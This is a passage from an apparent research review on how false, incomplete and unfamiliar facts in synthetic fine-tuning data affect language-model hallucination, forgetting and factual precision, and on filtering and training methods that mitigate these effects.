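A multiple-choice test can have the same weakness if it counts the student model's most probable option as its answer. The right option only has to be more probable than the few wrong ones listed, so a model that would often say something false in its own words can still score well.

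Krestnikov found some resistance to random errors. In another experiment, each problem appeared once with a right solution and once with a wrong one. In a model with 86 million parameters, the right answer's share was 59.0 percent when the errors were unpredictable, nine points above the 50 percent expected from frequency alone. When each right solution came with four different random errors, the share was 36 percent, compared with an expected 20. Differences in answer length accounted for some of that excess, but about 11 points remained when all the answers were equally long.

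When the errors followed a single consistent false rule, the same model gave the right and false answers nearly equal probability. The right answer's share was 48.8 percent, or 49.3 percent when the answers were equally long. When the models wrote out their own solutions, 52.8 percent were right after training with random errors and 35.5 percent after training with the consistent rule. The difference in probability share persisted in models with up to three billion parameters. The right answer did gain some advantage over one false rule of a different design, and Krestnikov has no explanation for that.

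When the errors all followed the same false rule, the model usually preferred whichever answer was more common in the training data. With 40 percent correct solutions and 60 percent false ones, it preferred the false answer in 72 percent of pairs. With 20 percent correct solutions, it did so in 90 percent.

Errors can also look scattered but follow a pattern. In another experiment, the false answers varied, but a single digit in the problem determined which one appeared, so the model could learn the pattern. The right answer's share fell to between 43 and 45 percent, though it remained more probable than the false answer matching the pattern. A teacher that always dated buildings two years too late would produce errors of this kind, and a developer who looked for repeated falsehoods would miss them because every wrong date would be different.

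These models were trained from scratch on formal mathematics data that contained far more contradictions than a typical dataset. Unlike a student model in supervised fine-tuning, they had no earlier knowledge to draw on. The experiments are therefore better evidence about which errors cancel out than about how much a given error rate harms a commercial model.

### Facts that the labels leave out

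In relation extraction, a model reads a text and lists the facts in it as triples, such as "Ted, lives in, New York". Developers can produce training data by giving a teacher model a triple, which serves as the label, and asking for a text that expresses it. If the teacher adds another fact, for example that New York has 8.4 million inhabitants, the label is incomplete.

Rogulsky, Popovic and Färber (2024), in *The Effects of Hallucinations in Synthetic Training Data for Relation Extraction*, call any such addition a hallucination. They distinguish relevant additions, the kind the student should extract, from irrelevant ones. Their main measure is recall, the share of the relevant facts in a text that the student finds.

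| Training data | Recall on sentences | Recall on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Complete labels | 93.0% | 68.8% |
| Relevant facts missing from the labels | 73.9% | 29.6% |

The experiments behind these drops simulated hallucination with incomplete labels rather than with facts invented by a teacher. For the sentence data, the researchers randomly deleted one fact from every label that had at least two, which removed 28 percent of all the facts. For the documents, they compared two versions of an existing dataset, an early one with an average of 12.5 facts per training document and a corrected one with 28.1 for the same number of documents. In another test, they kept the original labels but attached an unrelated text to each example. Recall on sentences fell to 73.0 percent, so the loss doesn't come simply from having fewer labels.

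Only one of Rogulsky and colleagues' experiments used additions written by a model. Llama 2 added details to each text, most of them irrelevant to the task, and recall fell by two points. The researchers explain that the student learns to extract certain kinds of facts and ignore the rest. They suspect that part of the small loss came from relevant facts that Llama 2 occasionally added.

Although the deleted facts were chosen at random, every incomplete label trained the student to leave out facts that the text stated, so the errors added up. The student listed far fewer facts, but those it listed were mostly right. Its precision therefore hardly changed on sentences and rose from 89.9 to 94.9 percent on documents, which would have led a developer who looked only at precision to prefer the worse student.

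Rogulsky and colleagues also used natural language inference (NLI) to find texts with added facts. They joined the triples in each label into one sentence and used an NLI model to test whether that sentence entailed the text. On a balanced sample of clean texts and texts with added facts, the better of two models reached an F1 of 92.2 percent. They did not train a student model on the filtered data.

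Nobody appears to have repeated the main experiment with relevant facts that a teacher actually added. The closest later test is in *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content* (2026), where the generated text is part of the input. A small model identified relations between concepts in academic abstracts, using descriptions of those concepts written by GPT-5 mini. The researchers swapped some descriptions at random to imitate hallucinations and measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each type of relation.

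| Descriptions | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 67.4 |
| As GPT-5 mini wrote them | 68.4 |
| 5% swapped | 68.3 |
| 10% swapped | 65.6 |
| 20% swapped | 65.2 |

The paper concludes that the method tolerates some hallucination, because making a fifth of the descriptions wrong lowered the score by about three points. But the original descriptions had raised the score by only one point, and with a tenth of them swapped for wrong ones, the model did worse than with no descriptions. The scores also varied by about five points across the five splits of the data, so even the ranking of these results is uncertain.

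## The view that unfamiliar answers do more harm than false ones

Training on a true answer can also harm a student model if learning an unfamiliar fact makes it lose familiar ones. Removing every false answer from a dataset would then remove only part of the danger.

### Learning to guess

By 2023 several researchers, including John Schulman, then at OpenAI, suspected that models learn to make things up when they are trained on answers containing facts they haven't already learned. *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with the question "When was John Estes born?" and the answer "1987". A model that has never come across Estes can still lower its loss by learning to answer such questions with a plausible year, and it may then do so for anyone it is asked about.

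Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this by training a Llama 2 model on multiple-choice questions. They spread the training answers evenly across A, B, C and D for questions familiar to the model, but split them evenly between B and C for unfamiliar ones. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's predictions moved toward an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer was. On familiar questions, it still favored the right letter.

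A student model that can't tell unfamiliar questions apart does best in training by giving each answer as often as it appears among those questions. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess".

The guess can be an admission of ignorance instead of a false claim. When the researchers changed the target answer for unfamiliar trivia questions to "I don't know", the trained model gave that reply more often the less familiar a question was. A control model that saw just as many of these replies in training, but not specifically on unfamiliar questions, used them about equally often whether or not a question was familiar.

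### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked whether such training also damages the model's existing knowledge. To measure that knowledge, they took true facts from Wikidata, a public database, and turned each into a question for Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked each question in ten different prompts, each beginning with four other questions and their answers. For every prompt, they recorded the model's answer when it always picked the most probable token and 16 more answers drawn at random according to its probabilities, for a total of 170 answers per question.

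| Category | Ten most-probable answers | 160 random draws | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All correct | Not needed | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some correct | Not needed | 23% |
| Weakly known | None correct | Some correct | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% |

The "unknown" label was largely accurate. After training on other facts, the model still correctly answered no more than 3.2 percent of the test questions labeled "unknown".

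Gekhman and colleagues then trained the model on sets of 6,142 facts with different shares of unknown ones. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data. By then it had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and they seriously reduced its accuracy. A model trained only on unknown facts got 95.6 percent of the highly known test questions right at the peak, but 55.8 percent after 50 passes.

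Across all the runs, the relationship was nearly linear. Learning unknown facts equal to a tenth of the training set lowered test accuracy by about 0.8 points, and learning the same number of known ones raised it by about 0.7. The effect extended to question types absent from the training data, but was smaller there, at about 0.3 points in each direction. For example, learning where an unfamiliar place is could make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

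Replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know" prevented most of this. When half the facts in the training set were unknown, the model's accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8 percent however long training went on, but it answered fewer than 60 percent of all the questions. With the original answers, it answered every question and its accuracy fell from 43.0 to 38.8 percent.

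At the early stopping point, a model trained only on highly known facts, the most familiar kind, scored 40.5 percent, lower than the 43.6 percent for a model trained on facts that it sometimes got right.

### True facts that displace other facts

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with open models. They define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before training, so they are measuring forgetting. They trained their main model, a Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, on 16,000 true facts, such as the country a place is in or the language of a book. Before training, the model could reliably recall half of these facts and could not recall the other half. The researchers kept other facts that it could reliably recall out of the training data, and tested it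 on those throughout training.

In the first pass or two, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93 percent. As it then began to learn the unknown facts, held-out accuracy fell to 78 percent, even though the training data contained no false statements. When the researchers left the unknown facts out, there was no such fall, and held-out accuracy finished at 95.8 percent.

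Two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, ended at about 85 percent accuracy with the unknown facts and 95 to 97 percent without them. Accuracy fell more on facts that a model only sometimes got right, dropping from about 64 to 43 percent in the small Qwen model.

However, leaving out the unknown facts also lowered the small model's score on weakly known facts. It scored about 14 percent on them after training on the full mixture, but only 4 or 5 percent after training on well-known facts alone. The researchers suggest that training on easy facts makes hard-to-retrieve facts even harder to retrieve.

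### Capacity, habit or interference

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the forgetting. The model might have limited capacity to store facts, so new ones push out old ones. It might learn to answer whether or not it has stored the relevant fact, since every training example rewards an answer. Or new facts might interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way.

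To separate these explanations, they taught the model invented facts about where places are. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question, the possible countries and the training method were the same for both. If the problem were capacity or a habit of answering, a million identifiers should do about as much damage as a million names.

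The model learned every invented fact, whether the places had name-like labels or identifiers. With a million name-like places, its accuracy on held-out real facts fell by 39 points. With identifiers, it fell by at most about 4 points, even at a million places. Replacing the countries with invented ones or with codes made little difference, so the damage depended on the place's name and hardly at all on the answer.

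The researchers also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of a name-like place name with pieces of identifiers. Before any training, they measured how similar the model's internal representation of each kind of name was to its representations of real cities, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. They then taught the model 10,000 facts about each kind of name.

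| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in held-out accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

To explain the pattern, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's factual memory as a single store that all facts share. Each subject has a representation $k$, a list of numbers, and each answer $y$ has a direction $u_y$. One training step on a new fact, with subject $n$ and answer $a$, changes the score of answer $y$ for some other subject $h$ by

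$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_a-\bar{u}\rangle\times\langle k_n,\,k_h\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\bar{u}$ is the average direction of the answers that the model currently predicts, and the angle brackets measure how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The first factor depends only on the answers, and the second only on the two subjects. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of Greece for Milan, in proportion to the similarity between Bergadena and Milan. After enough of these steps, Greece scores higher than Italy for Milan. The model first loses facts whose right answer has only a narrow lead, which fits the larger losses among facts that it sometimes got wrong before this training.

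The formula explains the direction of the effect better than its size. According to the account, the damage from many facts rises with their number times their average squared similarity. With the similarities in the table, this product is roughly 200,000 for a million identifiers and 5,000 for 10,000 name-like places, yet the name-like places did more damage. Much of the measured similarity is probably common to everything the model represents, and harmless.

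The experiment also doesn't quite rule out a learned habit of guessing. A model could learn to guess a country for any odd name that looks like a place, and that habit would spread to real places more readily than a habit learned from identifiers. Interference between similar names doesn't obviously explain why, in Gekhman and colleagues' data, training on facts about locations hurt answers about founders.

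Guessing and forgetting may well be separate problems. Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts that the model knew, whereas Kang and colleagues found blind guessing on questions that the model couldn't answer. Longer answers give some evidence that guessing is a habit. Becker and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on three versions of a set of conversational answers, in which it could already recall all, half or none of the factual claims. Each version had the same number of examples that declined to answer. They then asked for 500 biographies.

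| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies declined | Supported claims, as a share of those made |
|---|---|---|
| All | 214 | 51.8% |
| Half | 13 | 39.5% |
| None | 4 | 39.1% |

Raising the share of known claims from none to half changed almost nothing, but removing the remaining unknown claims made the model decline far more often. This looks more like a change in when the model attempts an answer than like gradual interference. The higher precision therefore came partly from declining to answer, and the total number of supported claims fell from 4,268 in the half-known condition to 2,679 with only known claims.

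The same researchers compared two ways of rewriting training answers. When they kept the claims that the model could recall, 56.2 percent of the claims in the trained model's biographies were supported. When they kept the claims from the model's own answers that Wikipedia supported, the figure was 42.3 percent. The first model declined 252 of the 500 requests and the second only 6, so this difference, too, partly reflects how often the models declined to answer. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* similarly found that student models did better when trained on answers that the model itself judged true.

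### Learning new facts without losing old ones

If interference causes the forgetting, a developer may be able to keep the unfamiliar answers and limit what they disturb. Kaplan and colleagues do this with self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the student restrains the later one. They train the student on known facts for one pass, so that it learns the format, and freeze a copy. Training then continues on all the facts with the loss

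$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\tau^2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\big(P_j\,\|\,Q_j\big)\right]$$

$$P_j=\mathrm{softmax}(z^{\text{copy}}_j/\tau),\qquad Q_j=\mathrm{softmax}(z_j/\tau)$$

The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$, is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The second penalizes the student when its predictions differ from those of the frozen copy. At each of the $n$ tokens in an example, $z_j$ is the student's list of raw scores for all possible tokens and $z^{\text{copy}}_j$ is the copy's. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum P\ln(P/Q)$, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows when the student gives little probability to tokens that the copy gave high probability. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the training examples.

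The weight $\lambda$, here 1, sets the strength of the penalty. The temperature $\tau$, here 0.5, sharpens both distributions, so a token that was twice as probable as another becomes four times as probable. The penalty therefore falls mostly on the copy's most probable tokens. The factor $\tau^2$ keeps the penalty's strength comparable when $\tau$ changes.

The table compares this method with several alternatives on the 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. A model has feed-forward layers as well as attention layers. The feed-forward layers process each position in a text separately and seem to hold much of the model's factual knowledge.

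| What training changes | Unknown facts learned | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Whole model, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Whole model, unknown facts left out | – | 95.8% |

Self-distillation reduced the loss from about 15 points to about 2, and the student learned nearly as many new facts. Methods that limit how far the model's parameters can move helped much less, and the best of them ended at 83.4 percent. Applying the penalty to only the copy's 76 most probable tokens worked about as well as using the whole vocabulary, but 76 random tokens gave no protection. The internal representations of held-out subjects also moved less with self-distillation, about as little as when the model learned facts about random identifiers.

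Training only the attention layers protected the old facts slightly better, but the student learned almost nothing new. It also did a little worse on the known facts in its training set (94.6 percent, compared with 99.0). This method may suit a developer who only wants to teach a style or a format, but it is less reliable in bigger models. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, training the whole attention block didn't prevent the forgetting, and the researchers had to train only one component of it.

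Real training data rarely consists of bare facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also trained the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca. Quality in the table is the share of the student's answers that a judge model preferred to reference answers, with each tie counting as half a win.

| Training | Held-out facts at the end | Fall from peak (points) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | – | 38.8% |
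| Standard | 79.5% | 7.4 | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 1.7 | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | 0.9 | 47.2% |

This result is weaker than the one with bare facts. The test had 229 facts, so 7.4 points is 17 facts. All three falls are measured from a peak of 86.9 percent, which the standard run reached after its third pass, when it was ahead of self-distillation. A developer who had stopped there would have seen no forgetting. The difference in quality between standard training and self-distillation is also within the usual variation between runs.

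### Training on invented people

Liu and colleagues keep unfamiliar facts from doing harm by storing them in a part of the model that they later discard. They use two modules, which are small sets of adjustable numbers added to a model without changing the original. The first module learns the facts in the training answers. The researchers then freeze it and, with it still attached, train the second module to write the answers. The second module doesn't need to guess because the first already supplies the facts. For actual use, they keep only the second module.

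The facts are eventually discarded, so they don't have to be true. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of fictitious people, which guarantees that the model has not already learned about them. Using fictitious people also allows several versions of the same person. One fact module might contain only Avery Linwood's birth year, and another only the birthplace. The writing module trains with each in turn and has to produce a different biography each time, so it learns to write only the facts that the attached model contains.

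They measured factual precision, leaving out vague claims, on questions about real people and medical topics.

| Training of Llama 3 8B | Biographies | Medical topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on Wikipedia text | 32.7% | 69.9% |
| Ordinary, on fictitious text | 15.4% | 64.4% |
| Two modules, on fictitious text | 45.3% | 74.4% |

The two-module biographies had an advantage in precision because they were shorter, averaging 16 claims instead of 21. But the method was still more precise when the researchers compared models that wrote answers of similar length. The writing module also seems to have learned almost none of the fictitious training facts. It scored 4.0 percent on short questions about them, about the same as a model that had never seen them. Ordinary training on the same material led to a score of 58.0 percent.

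Ordinary training on fictitious text more than halved the precision of biographies. The comparison may exaggerate the harm, because the ordinary training used settings chosen for the two-module method. It also can't separate the effects of falsehood and unfamiliarity, because text about invented people is both false and unfamiliar.

### False answers about familiar subjects

None of this shows that false answers are safe. Gekhman and colleagues avoided false facts because they suspected that these might behave differently from true ones. Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment also had no false facts, and their invented places have no true location for an answer to contradict.

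When researchers trained models on false answers, the damage was often greater than from unfamiliar ones. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) reports that a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model answered 28.75 percent of test questions exactly right after ordinary training. It scored 27.55 percent after training on true facts it did not know, and 10.75 percent after training on answers made false by shuffling them between questions of the same kind. These figures come from separate experiments, but differences in setup are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

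*In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast in older models. The researchers taught 2,000 facts to GPT-2, then 1,000 new ones that did not conflict with anything it had learned. The small version still got about 93 percent of the original facts right. They then trained it to contradict the newer facts. Its accuracy on the original 2,000, which were unrelated to the contradictions, fell below 60 percent, even when the researchers changed only 10 to 100 facts. With full fine-tuning, the model needed twice as many passes to learn the contradictions, which may account for some of the damage. But the damage also appeared when the researchers used the same training settings for both kinds of fact.

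Contradictory facts may also last longer in a model. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted facts into a PaLM model, then trained it on other material. Facts that conflicted with what the model had already learned outlasted both ordinary and scrambled facts. They also made false answers to unrelated prompts more likely.

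The interference account gives a reason to expect at least the direct damage, because interference is strongest between similar subjects and a false answer has the same subject as the fact it contradicts. Unfamiliar facts about other opera houses may slightly weaken the student's recall of the year 1973, but the false answer "1975" interferes with it much more. This account attributes the damage to conflict with what the student has already learned, and a correction can conflict as much as an error. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) points out that a model can't distinguish a true update that contradicts its existing knowledge from a falsehood, and that training a model against what it has learned can change its behavior well beyond that fact.

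## Whether filtering against reference documents improves the student

If students repeat their teachers' errors, removing claims that a reference document doesn't support should make a student more accurate, and a filter that catches more errors should help more. If moderate error rates do little harm, filtering should change little and may remove some useful examples. If unfamiliar content does more harm than errors, a reference document is the wrong thing to check against, because it can support true claims that the student hasn't learned. A filter based on what the student has already learned should then work better.

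### What a filter leaves behind

Take the checker from the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and a teacher whose answers contain 1,000 claims, 200 of them wrong. After filtering, 40 wrong claims and 720 right ones remain. The error rate has fallen from 20 percent to 40/760, or 5.3 percent, and a tenth of the right claims are gone. In general, if $e$ is the error rate before filtering, the rate afterwards is

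$$\frac{e\,(1-Se)}{e\,(1-Se)+(1-e)\,Sp}$$

As the data get cleaner, the same checker deletes more correct claims for each false one it removes. If fewer than one claim in a hundred is false, as may be the case in the generated documents of *Continually self-improving AI*, it would delete more than twelve correct claims for every false one.

Dropping whole answers is more wasteful than dropping single claims. If each answer contains five claims and errors are independent, a developer who rejects every answer with a flagged claim keeps only 25 percent of the answers, and 24 percent of those still contain a wrong claim.

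The errors that get through are also unlikely to be random, because a checker tends to miss the same kinds of mistake each time. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies this problem in linear regression, where a model is retrained on generated data that a verifier has screened. Screening reduces the random scatter in the model's estimates but can pull them toward the verifier's bias, so it helps only if the reduction in scatter outweighs the added bias. In a similar setting, *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) proves that a stricter verifier does not always lower the prediction error. Language models are very different from linear regressions, but the same trade-off could easily arise with a checker that rejects any claim not found in Wikipedia.

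### Documents against the model's own judgment

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* describes the most direct test so far. The researchers trained three open models of about seven billion parameters (Mistral, Llama 2 and Gemma) to write biographies, plot summaries and explanations of medical terms. They compared training on human-written text with training on text the model had generated itself. For biographies, the human-written text was the opening of the person's Wikipedia page. Each model generated ten answers per subject for its own training, so it was both teacher and student.

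They split the texts into claims and filtered them in one of two ways. The reference filter kept a claim if MiniCheck, the small entailment model, put the probability that the Wikipedia article supported it above 50 percent. The internal filter used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a claim is supported from the model's internal representation of it. Another language model then merged the surviving claims into a paragraph. If none survived, the training answer became an apology for not knowing about the subject.

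Because length affects precision and the internal filter removed more claims than the reference filter, the researchers gave every version of the training data the same number of claims per subject. They also trained a control student on the same number of randomly chosen generated claims. The table shows the results for Mistral on biographies of people who were not in the training data.

| Training data | Factual precision | Claims per answer | Refusals |
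|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Human-written text | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Human-written, internal filter | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Generated, random claims | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Generated, reference filter | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Generated, internal filter | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Filtering claims against reference documents beat random selection by 16 points here, and by 7 to 20 points across all nine combinations of model and subject area. This is evidence that a teacher's errors matter, at least for answers that depend on recall. But the student trained on randomly selected claims still scored 24 points higher than the untrained model, so more than half of the total improvement did not depend on filtering.

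Random selection is an imperfect control because the filters determined how many claims it kept. When the filters left no claims in an answer, the random version presumably became an apology too, which would explain why the student trained on random selections refused about as often as the others. The 16 points may therefore not include some of the benefit of learning when to refuse.

The internal filter beat the reference filter in every combination, by up to 8 points, although the data it produced were less accurate. Wikipedia supported 85.6 percent of the claims it kept for Mistral's biographies, against 100 percent, by definition, for the reference filter. (The second figure is a little flattering. When the researchers ran other subjects through the same steps and checked the merged paragraphs, support was 94.4 percent, and some of the errors had come from the merging.)

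The strongest evidence that familiarity matters comes from the human-written text. Filtering it with the probe raised precision by 6 to 30 points in eight of the nine combinations; in the ninth, the probe rejected every claim. The researchers assumed that all of this text was true, so removing errors can't explain the gain. The internal filter's advantage over the reference filter was also generally largest for the rarest subjects, which fits the familiarity explanation.

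The researchers go further and suggest that unfamiliar claims in the human text did more harm than false claims in the generated text. The fairest test of this compares the human text with the randomly filtered text, which still contained the model's errors. The student trained on the randomly filtered text was more precise than the one trained on human text in six combinations and less precise in three, so the evidence favors their suggestion but isn't conclusive.

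### How the answers became more precise

The student trained with the internal filter was the most precise, but it also said much less. By the averages in the table, it made about 8 supported claims and 2 or 3 unsupported ones per biography, compared with roughly 19 and 44 for the untrained model. It declined to answer for 29 percent of the people. Whether this is an improvement depends on the use. It may suit a travel app, but a reader who wants to know about an obscure architect gets less than half as much correct information from it.

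The claims also became vaguer. The researchers looked at about a hundred claims on which the filters disagreed. For the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer, only the probe accepted "Raumer published books", while only MiniCheck accepted the claim that he became a professor at the University of Halle. Two people rated 100 biographies by the student trained on internally filtered data for detail, giving an average of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 2. One biography consisted of the sentence "Kurt Eberhard came to prominence." Vague claims are easier to support, so precision may have risen partly because the student's claims were vaguer, as well as fewer.

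In this experiment, MiniCheck filtered the training data, supplied the labels used to train the probes, and graded the finished students. When the researchers compared it with human labels on about 3,000 claims, it was right 83.1 percent of the time, about a point less than GPT-4o. A student could therefore score higher by learning to write claims that MiniCheck accepts, whether or not they were true. This wouldn't obviously favor the internal filter over the reference filter, which selected claims by MiniCheck's scores, but it would favor both over random selection. The 16-point difference therefore needs to be confirmed with a different grader.

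Another result suggests that the students learned a way of answering more than facts. Training Mistral on filtered biographies raised its precision on plot summaries from 13.6 percent to 58.8 percent with the reference filter and 59.7 percent with the internal one. It refused only about 3 percent of these requests. Facts about people's lives don't tell a model what happens in a novel, so the training must have changed how much it asserted. The researchers didn't include randomly selected claims in this comparison, so it's hard to say how much of the transfer came from filtering and how much from shorter answers.

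The results were different on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. Mistral scored slightly higher with the reference filter than with the internal one, 72.9 percent against 71.0, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. The untrained model scored 68.3 percent, and training on human-written answers lowered this to 44.2 percent. The student trained with the reference filter declined 19 percent of the questions. If its score leaves out those refusals, as it appears to, it answered about 59 percent of all the questions correctly, fewer than before training.

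In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined the two kinds of filter and made the trade-off adjustable. They had Mistral write biographies and rate its confidence in each claim, then removed the least confident claims until the share supported by Wikipedia reached a chosen target. The student trained on these shortened biographies, with the target stated in the prompt. When the target was 100 percent, 23.6 percent of its new biographies contained only supported claims, compared with none from the untrained model. When the target was 90 percent, the share of biographies that met it rose from 5.5 percent before training to 12.6 percent after. More precise biographies again contained fewer facts.

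### Using natural language inference to find familiar answers

An NLI model can also filter data without a reference document. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter called NOVA, which compares each target answer with answers the student gives before training. NOVA samples several answers to the same prompt and groups those that entail each other, meaning they are equivalent. The target's score is the share of samples in the group that matches it. If seven of ten samples date the Opera House to 1973 and two to 1975, a target answer of 1973 scores 0.7 and one of 1975 scores 0.2.

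NOVA adjusts this score for how widely the samples scatter in the model's internal representations, then combines the resulting ranking with one for general quality. It does not check whether any answer is true. If the student wrongly answered 1975 in seven samples, a false target giving that year would get the 0.7.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on the 5 percent of examples that ranked highest. Biography precision was 50.3 percent, compared with 42.4 percent after training on all of Alpaca. With a version of Alpaca answered by GPT-4, the figures were 50.5 and 41.9 percent. A 70-billion-parameter model gained about as much, from 53.7 to 60.9 percent. Unlike the students that learned from filtered claims, these models answered every request and stated about as many facts as before, so neither refusals nor shorter answers can explain the gain.

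The reduction in data explains part of NOVA's gain. Three other selection methods that don't consider familiarity also kept 5 percent of the examples and reached 47.9 to 48.2 percent on the original Alpaca. NOVA's own approach accounts for the remaining gain of about two points. A comparison within the GPT-4 version suggests that familiarity plays a larger role. MT-Bench, in the last column, measures how well a model follows instructions in conversation.

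| Training examples | Biography precision | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41.9% | 64.3 |
| Top 5% for quality only | 43.7% | 65.2 |
| Top 5% for familiarity only | 55.6% | 48.6 |
| Top 5% for both (NOVA) | 50.5% | 64.6 |

Selecting only familiar answers produced the most accurate biographies but a much worse assistant, so a developer who judged datasets only by precision would choose the wrong one. Because Si and colleagues did not compare NOVA with a filter based on reference documents, their results support the view that familiarity matters but don't show that it matters more than truth.

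Some methods keep the doubtful material and change how the student uses it. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, train a model to list its uncertain claims at the end of an answer. They report that the model stays helpful while separating its certain claims from its uncertain ones. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) puts the generated answer into the prompt of a teacher copy of the model, and the student learns from that copy's predictions instead of imitating the answer. This method gained 5.2 points without filters, and two filters, neither using reference documents, added 2.7 and 2.3 points. With the filters off and 75 percent of the answers wrong, it lost 1.9 points, while ordinary fine-tuning lost 5.7 and ended below the untrained model. The benefit of filtering therefore depends partly on the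 training method.

### Writing from the documents in the first place

A developer can also give the teacher the reference document before it writes. *It's All Training* does this for all of SYNTH, a training set of almost 80 billion tokens that starts from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One model writes questions about each passage, and another answers them, given the passage and a related one. A fifth of the questions are unanswerable, absurd or ambiguous, and their target answers train the model to decline, correct the question or hedge.

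Several models were trained from scratch on SYNTH alone, then asked about 500 people, places and other subjects from the source articles. The larger SYNTH model and OLMoE, a model trained on web text, are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token.

| Model | Supported, as a share of supported and contradicted claims | Supported, as a share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
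| SYNTH, 600 million parameters | 79.3% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3, 600 million | 65.7% | 31.6% |
| SYNTH, 13 billion (1 billion in use) | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| OLMoE, 7 billion (1 billion in use) | 82.6% | 33.4% |

The paper calls the first column precision, but the second is closer to what other studies measure as factual precision. The SYNTH models did best on the second column, and they were trained on far less text than the others.

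However, the SYNTH models had been trained on these subjects. On 600 Wikipedia articles outside the source collection, the larger SYNTH model declined to answer about 67 percent of the subjects, up from 20 percent, and its precision by the first measure fell from 82 to 62 percent. OLMoE declined only 7 percent and kept a precision of 81 percent. Grounding in documents taught the SYNTH model many of the facts in those documents and to decline fairly reliably on other subjects. When it answered about an unfamiliar subject, it was wrong more often than OLMoE, the web-trained model.

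To isolate the effect of the data, the researchers trained another 600-million-parameter model of the same design directly on English Wikipedia, and a third on educational documents. After further training in answering questions, both scored 16 to 17 points below the SYNTH model on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points below it on open questions. Text generated from Wikipedia is unlikely to be more accurate than Wikipedia, so SYNTH's advantage must come mainly from how it presents facts, through questions, explanations and repetition. Nobody has trained the same model on SYNTH-style answers written without the passages, which would show what grounding contributes.

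Generating training text from documents can supply facts that neither the teacher nor the student had, which no filter can do. When the researchers continued training the 600-million-parameter model on text generated from telecommunications articles and technical standards, its factual precision on the standards rose from 21.5 to 38.8 percent.

### Five training methods that did not hold up

A reference check can also be used to choose which of a model's own answers it is trained to prefer. Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods for making models more factual, four of which use retrieved documents this way. They could not fully reproduce any of the five. The table gives one main result for each method.

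| Method | How it trains the model | Published result | Reproduced result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Toward answers with higher factual precision | Biographies 5.6 points more precise than with ordinary preference training | 2.6 points |
| FactAlign | With good or bad labels for answers and single sentences | F1 up 24.8 points | F1 down 2.6 points |
| KnowRL | With rewards for correct answers and for refusals | Accuracy on attempted trivia questions from 1.9 to 4.6% | From 2.0 to 5.7% |
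| FactGRPO | With rewards for supported claims | Biography precision from 25.9 to 47.1% | From 35.8 to 36.9% |
| FAITH | With an estimate in the prompt of whether it knows the answer | Precision up 1.2 points | Up 0.3 points |

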